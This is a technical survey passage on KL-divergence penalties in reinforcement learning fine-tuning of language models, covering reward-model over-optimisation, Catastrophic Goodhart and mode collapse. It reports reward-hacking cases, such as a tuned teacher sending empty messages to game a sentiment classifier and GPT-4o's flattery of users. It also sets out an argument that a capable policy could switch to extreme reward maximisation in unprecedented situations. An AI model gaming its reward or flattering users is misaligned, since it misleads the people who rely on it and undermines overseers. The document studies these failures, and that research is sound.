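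An estimator with the right value can still train the policy towards the wrong target. Developers can either subtract the estimate from the reward or put it in the training loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested both methods on a small model of binary sequences whose divergence has an exact formula. Among the configurations it compared, only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient. In the loss, k1 has no effect on average, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own samples is zero. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that the gradient of k3 is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), while k2 has the correct gradient despite its biased value. Using k3 in the loss therefore preserves variety but barely discourages occasional gibberish. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a sampled estimator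 whose value and gradient are both unbiased.

No estimator can fully compensate for behaviour that is too rare to sample. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), some of the outputs under study never appeared in 4 million samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) used about 4.3 billion samples per benchmark estimate, and its estimates for the rarest events were still noisy. If an event turns up 20 times, its estimated probability has a relative error of about 22%, however many samples were drawn.

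Sampling the reference policy can at least show that making a behaviour certain would require a large KL divergence. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 66,000 responses to a prompt, its probability is below 4.5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, so making it certain on that prompt would require more than 10 nats. Four million samples without the behaviour raise this lower bound only to about 14 nats.

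### When the reference policy is only a prediction of people

A low KL divergence from a trustworthy policy is reassuring, because anything that policy never does stays impossible. But a pretrained model predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, because of this difference, the KL penalty could fail to constrain a capable enough system.

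A tuned policy can have a small KL divergence from a model that closely imitates people and still have a large divergence from people. Suppose people never take some action, and the model gives it a probability of 1%. The model is still a good imitation, since the divergence from people to the model is only 0.01 nats. If the tuned policy is identical to the model, its divergence to the model is zero, but its divergence to people is infinite, because it sometimes takes the action that people never take.

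The rest of the argument has four premises:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, because its data don't rule them out.
2. Reinforcement learning can find these actions and amplify them.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A careful predictor gives simple behaviour more probability than complicated behaviour, especially in unfamiliar situations.

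A policy can therefore optimize reward to an extreme while its KL divergence stays low. If the reward is imperfect, this may be what people hoped the penalty would prevent.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised predictor, Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. Any program that predicts people well has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising reward. Both fit the past equally well, so past data cannot separate them. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second program keeps at least a 2⁻²⁰ share of the first one's weight, about one in a million. Following it then adds at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence in total, however long the policy goes on maximising reward.

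More data help only as simple, unprecedented events run out, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They don't think the problem is specific to KL divergence. Under a limit on total variation distance, another common measure, only reward-maximising actions become more probable, even when the reference policy is perfect.

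The upper bound on the KL divergence grows with the size of the switch. A program that searches for reward-maximising actions might need 1,000 extra bits rather than 20, which would raise the bound to 693 nats. That is far above the limit for a single reply, but an agent that acts for months with a separate limit on each step could accumulate that much.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mistral's pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student in 256-token conversations, and a tuned policy played the teacher. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1 by a sentiment classifier. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, so they built a policy whose total KL divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

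The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to get empty replies. The classifier rated these as neutral, worth 0.5, and the short turns left room for more turns. Nearly all the KL divergence came from the beginning of the transcript. Once it contained a few silent turns, the reference policy assigned a higher probability to further silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it sent empty messages only some of the time.

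GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untuned model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat policy's in 89%. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the total KL budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, even though the divergence per token had fallen. They advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence.

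The experiment supports the premises about amplification and simple behaviour better than the one about reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. They also infer that the policy was more than 10 nats from real human text, because they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who repeatedly answered a student with silence. This is plausible, but nobody has counted such conversations. Pretrained models also tend to continue any repetition in their context, so the low KL divergence of silence may reflect that tendency more than well-founded uncertainty about what teachers do. Silence might have a much higher KL divergence from a supervised fine-tuned model, which is the usual reference policy today.

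### A reference policy that asks for help

They propose changing the reference policy. A normal Bayesian predictor averages over its hypotheses, whereas a "pessimistic" one gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. Suppose three equally plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0. The average is 2%, so a policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the normal predictor. The pessimistic probability is 0, so the policy's divergence from the pessimistic predictor is infinite. As long as the true description of people is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic predictor never gives an action a higher probability than people would, and a limit on the divergence from it also limits the divergence from people.

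These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. Earlier work proved that these requests become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such a predictor for language, even approximately. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but hesitate to recommend using an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic.

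Readers in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, objected that the plan stops working once people want a system to do what they can't. One argued that people can judge unfamiliar results better than unfamiliar methods. Someone might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if it took steps that no person would have thought of. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate what deserves a reward can probably extrapolate what counts as normal behaviour too. Cohen and colleagues concede much of the objection and claim only that their approach could lead to decent superhuman performance without catastrophe. A further suggestion in the discussion was to apply the penalty at several scales, for instance to a summary of a conversation as well as to its tokens. A summary such as "the teacher ignored the student throughout" might be far more unusual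 than any single empty reply, but the idea is untested.

### What a KL limit rules out

A limit on KL divergence restricts behaviour that the reference policy almost never produces much more than behaviour it produces only occasionally. The divergence does not depend directly on how harmful the behaviour is. If the reference policy calls a chemical "safe" 98% of the time and "unsafe" 2% of the time, always writing "unsafe" gives a divergence of 3.9 nats, whether or not it is true. Ending every reply with a harmless slogan that the reference policy would write once in 10²⁰ replies gives a divergence of 46 nats.

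Raising a behaviour's probability slightly requires even less KL divergence. Raising it from one in a million to 1% takes 0.08 nats, and if the reward model mistakenly gives that behaviour 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when extreme errors like this are common enough, a policy can get unlimited reward under a KL penalty while being no better than the reference policy.

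Developers can change how much KL divergence a given change in behaviour requires by changing the reference policy. If supervised fine-tuning reduces an unwanted behaviour from 1% of replies to one in a million, the KL divergence needed to produce it in every reply rises from 4.6 to 13.8 nats. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues built a temperature of 0.7 into the reference policy, which turns odds of 1,000 to 1 between two tokens into odds of about 19,000 to 1.

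"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes an accident in which a reversed sign trained the model to write sexually explicit text. The accident shows that a KL limit may do little to prevent behaviour that is an ordinary part of the pretraining text. If the starting model, a GPT-2 trained on novels, wrote something sexually explicit in just 1 of every 20,000 continuations, a policy could write only such continuations with a KL divergence of 9.9 nats, within the 10 nats allowed when training for cheerfulness.

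## Over-optimisation of an imperfect reward model

A KL limit protects a policy only if the reward model is accurate on the responses the limit allows. Testing this requires distinguishing the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, from the true reward, which is the quality the score is meant to measure. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall.

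### Why errors grow with distance

Selecting responses with high scores partly selects for the reward model's errors, even close to the reference policy. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. The response with the highest proxy reward out of 16 then scores 2.5 above the mean on average, with 1.25 from quality and 1.25 from error. The score overstates the gain, but the response is still much better than average.

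Further from the pretrained model, the reward model's errors can be worse because no comparisons cover the responses there. The 5,000 four-way choices that Ziegler and colleagues used for each style task contained 20,000 samples from the untuned GPT-2. A kind of response that GPT-2 gives once in a million samples has only a 2% chance of appearing among them. Yet a policy 6.2 nats from GPT-2 can give such responses half the time. If the reward model overrates them, training will make them more common, with no comparison to correct the mistake.

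### What happened when people judged the results

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) measured over-optimisation by training several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different KL coefficients. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labelers liked the summaries less while the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats in total, far more than the 6 to 10 nats in the 2019 style tasks. For a summary of at most 48 tokens, 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token.

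One weakness of the reward model was that it undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. When labelers made such edits, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested on these edits scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

ROUGE, an older metric based on word overlap, was worse than the learned reward models. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on samples from the supervised models but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on samples from the model tuned with human feedback. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimised the learned reward models.

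### A reward model in place of the labelers

Tracing the whole curve takes far more human judgments than it is affordable to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

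The true reward followed simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the untuned policy's reward is zero,

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The second can't hold very close to the reference policy, where it gives an infinitely steep slope.

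With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the reward from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, corresponding to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. At 25 nats, the gain is back to zero, so the policy is no better than the one it started from. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to reach that point, so over-optimisation reduces its gain only slowly as n grows. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reward peaks at 20 nats and the gain returns to zero at 148 nats.

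Neither the coefficients nor the KL divergences can be compared between methods. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true reward and to lower it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

These curves are averages, and the results for single prompts are less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 samples by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a much higher proxy score, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would probably prefer the sponge, which shows that the gold model only approximates human judgment.

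Independent, normally distributed error can't explain why the true reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of any gain in proxy reward is real (half, in the best-of-16 example). The true reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Since it does fall, the errors must either have some other distribution, such as one with more extreme values, or depend on the kind of response. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the reward model's failure outside its training data. For instance, if longer answers are better in that data, the model might learn to score length highly and do the same for answers far longer than any in the data.

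### What moves the peak

A larger proxy reward model lowers b, which moves the peak further from the reference policy and makes it higher. In the invented best-of-n case, halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the peak from 6.25 to 25 nats and doubles the gain at the peak. In reinforcement learning, a hardly changed with the proxy's size, but the peak is very sensitive to b, and lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves it from 20 to 41 nats.

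More comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

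Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing rule for data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean when n is large, and choosing it gives a KL divergence of about log n, so the gain can grow only with the square root of the divergence. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second ceiling. With a KL budget of K, the gain is at most

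σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. With 5,000 comparisons, a budget above 9.2 nats is useless if p is 1, and a budget above 4.6 nats is useless if p is 0.01. Nobody knows p for real text, so the formula is a better guide to changing a budget than to setting one. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

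They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, and this fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted almost as well. The experiments used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and reweighting of fixed samples, so they don't show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning follows the same rule. The theory also explains why the true reward levels off, but not why it falls. Its ideal reward model gives an average score to any response that the comparisons don't cover, while a real one may give it a very high score.

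Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits direct preference optimization and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. But a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so there is stronger evidence that the true reward rises and then falls than that it follows a particular curve. Correcting for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

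### Whether the penalty does more than stop training early

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty earned more proxy reward than policies trained without one, but no more true reward. The penalty made training settle at a certain distance from the starting policy, which had the same effect on true reward as stopping an unpenalised run at that distance. In the earlier calculation with three replies, the penalised policy earned more reward at the same divergence, but that calculation assumed every reward was correct. If the reward model is wrong, the extra proxy reward may not bring any extra true reward.

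They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent policy. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why. Lambert takes the opposite view, that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance but may need more training steps to reach that distance.

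Later experiments suggest that how a penalty works can affect the true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed penalty, a penalty that weakens over successive rounds, and a penalty that resets its reference to the latest policy after each round. The weakening penalty beat the fixed one on gold reward, and resetting beat both. The weakening and resetting penalties aim at the same policy if every round reaches its optimum, so the difference between them must come from the path training takes. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the policy near the good region it reached in the previous round.

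*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests more directly whether closeness makes a reward model reliable. Its method estimates which responses the reward model's training data support and keeps the policy to those. The gold reward kept improving at KL divergences where ordinary penalised training had already started to over-optimise. This supports the premise that reward models are more reliable near their training data. But KL divergence from the reference policy is a rough measure of nearness, because a policy can move far while staying among well-covered responses, or move only slightly towards a response that the data don't cover at all.

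### When errors can be extreme

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues find that what a KL penalty can guarantee depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls at least as fast as some exponential as t grows, as with a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

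When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty still improves quality. Suppose quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy at a penalty coefficient of β raises the average of each by 1/β, so half of the gain in proxy reward is always a gain in quality. At β = 1, quality rises by 1 for a KL divergence of 1 nat, and at β = 0.1 it rises by 10 for 100 nats. More generally, the paper proves that average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, as long as quality has no upper limit.

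This guarantee fails when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is t⁻². Errors above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion and average 2 million. A policy can raise the total probability of responses with these errors to 0.001, keep their relative probabilities the same, and leave everything else almost unchanged. This adds about 2,000 to the mean proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. With rarer, larger errors, a policy can gain more proxy reward with a smaller KL divergence.

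| Errors above | Probability under the reference policy | Raised to | Added proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 20 | 0.082 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001 | 200,000 | 0.003 |

If the errors are independent of quality, none of these policies is better than the reference policy. No value of β prevents this, because the reward grows without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the errors are instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference policy can gain at most 0.2 in average reward from them, and a gain of 1,000 would require 500,000 nats.

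The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. A one-in-a-trillion response will not turn up among the policy's samples unless less extreme errors lead towards it. Kwa and colleagues also think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow under an ordinary penalty, in which case the true reward might still rise. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL limit, or a controller that targets one. Under either, a policy that already gets a huge reward from occasional errors gains more by making those errors worse than by keeping its other responses good.

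### The tails of two real reward models

The same paper examines two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, while the shape of Starling's distribution was ambiguous. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model also looked roughly normal, so the researchers concluded that its reward is probably light-tailed on realistic text.

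They also used an automated search to find token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average, and Llama would almost never generate it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in mean reward at a KL divergence of 13 nats, which is far less reward per nat than in the table.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. A sample of 16,000 shows little about events rarer than one in several thousand, and the theorem depends on events that may be millions of times rarer than that. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Finally, because the score is the sum of quality and error, a light-tailed score makes light-tailed error likely but doesn't prove it.

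Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a reward model that is exact for very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on average ones. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then go to average responses with large positive errors, because a large error is much more common than equally large quality. The quality of the selected responses levels off at about 1, however strict the selection on the score. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better average responses need a smaller error to reach a high score, so the selected responses cluster near 1.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that such a dependence explains why Gao and colleagues found a decline even though reward models appear to have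 light tails. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, which could cause a decline without any dependence.

### Comparing the remedies

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL limit doesn't fix the underlying problem, since the policy still maximises a flawed reward, only over a smaller region. It favours correcting the reward instead. One way to do this is to train an ensemble of reward models, often from different random seeds, and combine their scores. If three models give one reply 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5 and another reply 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, the average favours the first and the minimum favours the second. Using the minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the reply, but it fails when all of them make the same mistake, which is likely if they share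 a base model or the labelers' habits.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares ensembles and a KL penalty with its own method, which penalises changes in the size of the signals passing through the network's last layer. All used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the paper's method's replies to those of each alternative, so a lower figure means the alternative did better.

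| Alternative | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72% | 69% | 62% | 81% |
| PPO with no remedy | 76% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59% | 46% | 51% | 57% |
| Ensemble, average score | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Ensemble, average minus a term for disagreement | 59% | 64% | 49% | 40% |

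On the first three test sets, PPO with no remedy did worse than skipping reinforcement learning, as one would expect if it had passed the peak. Every remedy helped. The KL penalty did best on harmlessness, and some form of ensemble did best on the other three. However, the remedies were not compared directly with one another, and the researchers had an interest in their own method doing best. They also compared finished policies rather than policies at the same KL divergence, so the KL penalty may have succeeded here by acting as a form of early stopping.

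Early stopping is easy to add, but it guarantees little, because developers can't observe the true reward directly and the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward peaks. They have to find the peak by asking people to judge the policy at intervals, or predict it from formulas fitted to earlier runs.

Labelling new responses from the current policy addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model is then retrained on the kind of responses the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a given distance d into k rounds, each with a retrained reward model, should add b d log k to the true reward, if a and b stay the same in each round. In the invented case that peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8, four rounds would add about 2.5. Because the added reward grows with the logarithm of k, each extra round adds less than the one before.

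Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. The reward models became more reliable over the rounds, but for most versions of the method the gains faded after three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than training on only the latest. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was safest, since policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and a gold model labels more consistently than people do.

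Replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence offers a stronger mathematical guarantee. Chi-squared is the average of the ratio π/π_ref over the tuned policy's responses, minus 1. It averages the ratio itself, where KL averages the logarithm, so it grows much faster when a policy favours rare responses. For the three policies in the heavy-tail table, it is about 100, 1 million and 10 billion. By a standard inequality,

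increase in mean error ≤ √(chi-squared × variance of the error under the reference policy)

If the error's variance is 0.25 and chi-squared is at most 4, errors can add no more than 1 point to the mean reward. Training on samples from the reference policy tends to keep that variance small, so the bound comes close to giving the premise the measure of distance it needs, one within which errors stay small on average. The variance must be finite, which is true for a tail of t⁻³ but just fails for a tail of t⁻².

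A chi-squared penalty restricts useful changes much more tightly than a KL penalty does. Making a behaviour certain when the reference policy shows it once in 20,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 9.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 20,000. The optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty raises a response's probability in proportion to its reward above a cutoff, rather than exponentially, so it also benefits more slowly from a good reward model. Chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate from samples, since a few responses with very large probability ratios can dominate the average. None of the experiments by Gao, Wolf, Miao and their colleagues tested this penalty.

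All these remedies treat the labels as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out another source of over-optimisation, the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. When labelers favoured copied summaries in 2019, even a perfect model of their choices would have rewarded copying, and new labels from the same people would have reinforced that preference.

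## How fine-tuned models drift, and whether the penalty is still needed

Drift is a change in a tuned policy's behaviour, away from the reference policy, that nobody asked for. It takes four main forms, which differ in where the probability goes:

- Loss of fluency: probability moves to text that the reference policy almost never writes, such as strings of repeated words.
- Loss of variety: probability gathers on a few of the responses that the reference policy already gives.
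- Exaggerated manner: probability moves towards one end of a range that the reference policy's responses already cover, such as the longest or most flattering replies.
- Change of character: probability moves to a coherent voice that the pretraining text contains but the reference policy seldom uses.

A KL penalty resists these very unequally, as some invented examples show.

| Drift | Change in the policy | KL divergence (nats) |
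|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Always writes a string with a reference probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 |
| Variety | Always gives the same one of 20 equally likely answers | 3.0 |
| Manner | Lengthens normally distributed replies by two standard deviations | 2.0 |
| Character | Always uses a voice found in 1 of 1,000 reference replies | 6.9 |

A limit of 10 nats would exclude the gibberish and allow everything else in the table. Drift in a real model can have causes other than a weak penalty, and people who report it rarely blame the penalty.

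### Loss of fluency

R1-Zero is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, mainly rewarding correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

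A KL penalty evidently doesn't prevent this, since *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists R1 among the models trained with one. This may be because switching language adds divergence mostly at the moment of the switch. Once a passage is in Chinese, the reference policy also gives Chinese a high probability, so continuing in Chinese adds little more. Continued silence added little divergence for the same reason in the teaching experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

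*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe for reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also reports gibberish and repeated words in very long samples. It attributes them to how GRPO averages the training loss, first over the tokens in each sample and then over samples. A token in a 10,000-token sample therefore counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token sample, so training does little to correct bad patterns that appear mainly in long samples. Giving every token equal weight made training more stable.

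Ma and colleagues blame a missing constraint for the collapse they observed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by PPO with no KL penalty, once on general prompts scored by a reward model and once on programming problems scored by running tests. In both cases the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly while the KL divergence shot up. But they had raised the learning rate until even a run with the default penalty began to collapse, so the experiment shows what can happen in aggressive training and is weaker evidence about ordinary runs.

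### Loss of variety

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that tuning on human feedback helped models handle unfamiliar inputs but could substantially reduce the variety of their output, according to *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026). Training with verifiable rewards can also reduce variety. In the first experiments for *DAPO*, entropy fell quickly, and the samples for some prompts became nearly identical.

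That paper identifies clipping as part of the cause. PPO and GRPO stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has grown by 20% since the policy generated the current samples. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Going from 1% to 50% therefore takes at least 22 rounds of sampling. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%, which reduces the minimum to 16 rounds, and this change kept entropy higher. It keeps the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

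Tomihari finds another cause in the network's features. A model scores each possible next token by combining its features with that token's output weights. Rewarding a token in one context moves its output weights towards that context's features, which also raises its score wherever the features are similar. Features from different samples often are similar. Their average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.61 for one 2.8-billion-parameter model and 0.66 for a 3-billion-parameter one. If all features had the same length, an update that raised a token's score by 1 in its own context would raise it by about 0.6 in a typical other context. The policy mostly samples tokens it already prefers, so rewarding them makes it more confident in general. Samples with negative rewards have the opposite effect, and the argument covers only one component of each update, so it explains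 why variety tends to fall but doesn't prove that it must.

Even perfect training might not preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two responses under the policy that is optimal for a KL-penalised reward:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

Suppose the reference policy gives two replies equally often, and their rewards are 1.00 and 0.99. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy gives the better one e^(0.01/0.001), or about 22,000, times as often. If the rewards are equal, as they are when a program marks both answers correct, this factor is 1, so a correct solution that is nine times as common as another under the reference policy stays nine times as common at every β.

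*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. It proves that any response with nonzero probability under the reference policy keeps a nonzero probability, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a response that appears once in 22,000 samples adds no variety that a user would notice.

Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π) doesn't reliably help either. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the second reply gets about 5% of the probability, which is far more than before but still very little for a reply that is almost as good. When two replies have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is again the same as under the reference policy.

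### Changing the target to keep variety

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Under the usual penalty, two good responses are equally likely at the optimum if r(y) + β log π_ref(y) is the same for both. They therefore give a rare good response a bonus that makes it as likely as a common one. For a solution nine times rarer than another, the bonus at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. The later conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports more variety with no loss of quality for language models and a model that designs molecules.

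This works only if the reward correctly identifies good responses. With a learned reward, the largest bonuses would go to high-scoring responses that the reference policy rarely produces, which are the ones the reward model is most likely to have overrated.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to maximising the average reward. A KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, and must be carefully tuned to succeed. The paper's method divides the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability. This trains the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two answers that each earn a reward of 1 should be equally likely. A KL penalty can still keep the policy near the pretrained model, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

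Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, keep the usual penalty and vary its strength between prompts. "Sharpening" is their word for improving first attempts while narrowing the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts. They replace the average reward with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds, and prove that the optimal policy has the familiar form with a different coefficient for each prompt:

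β_eff = β / [k (1 − p*)^(k−1)]

where p* is the optimal policy's own chance of success on that prompt. The table works this out for β = 0.5.

| Success rate of the reference policy | Optimum for one attempt | Optimum for pass@8 | β_eff for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 20% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 88% | 52% | 11 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90% | about 625,000 |

When the reference policy already succeeds 90% of the time, eight attempts almost never all fail, so there is almost nothing to gain by changing it and the effective penalty is very large. On the hard prompt, the penalty is weaker than usual, and the optimal success rate is 20% rather than 7%. Developers can estimate the reference policy's success rate on each prompt once, before training, and then use an ordinary algorithm. Matrenok and colleagues report that this works as well as methods that draw several samples per prompt, with a fraction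 of the compute. However, a user who sees only one reply would prefer the ordinary optimum on the two easier prompts, so k should reflect how many attempts people will make.

### Exaggerated manner and changes of character

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly attributes the flattery to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had limited flattery. It doesn't mention a weak KL penalty as the cause. Fein and colleagues' measurements are consistent with a fault in the reward, since the reward models they tested often preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

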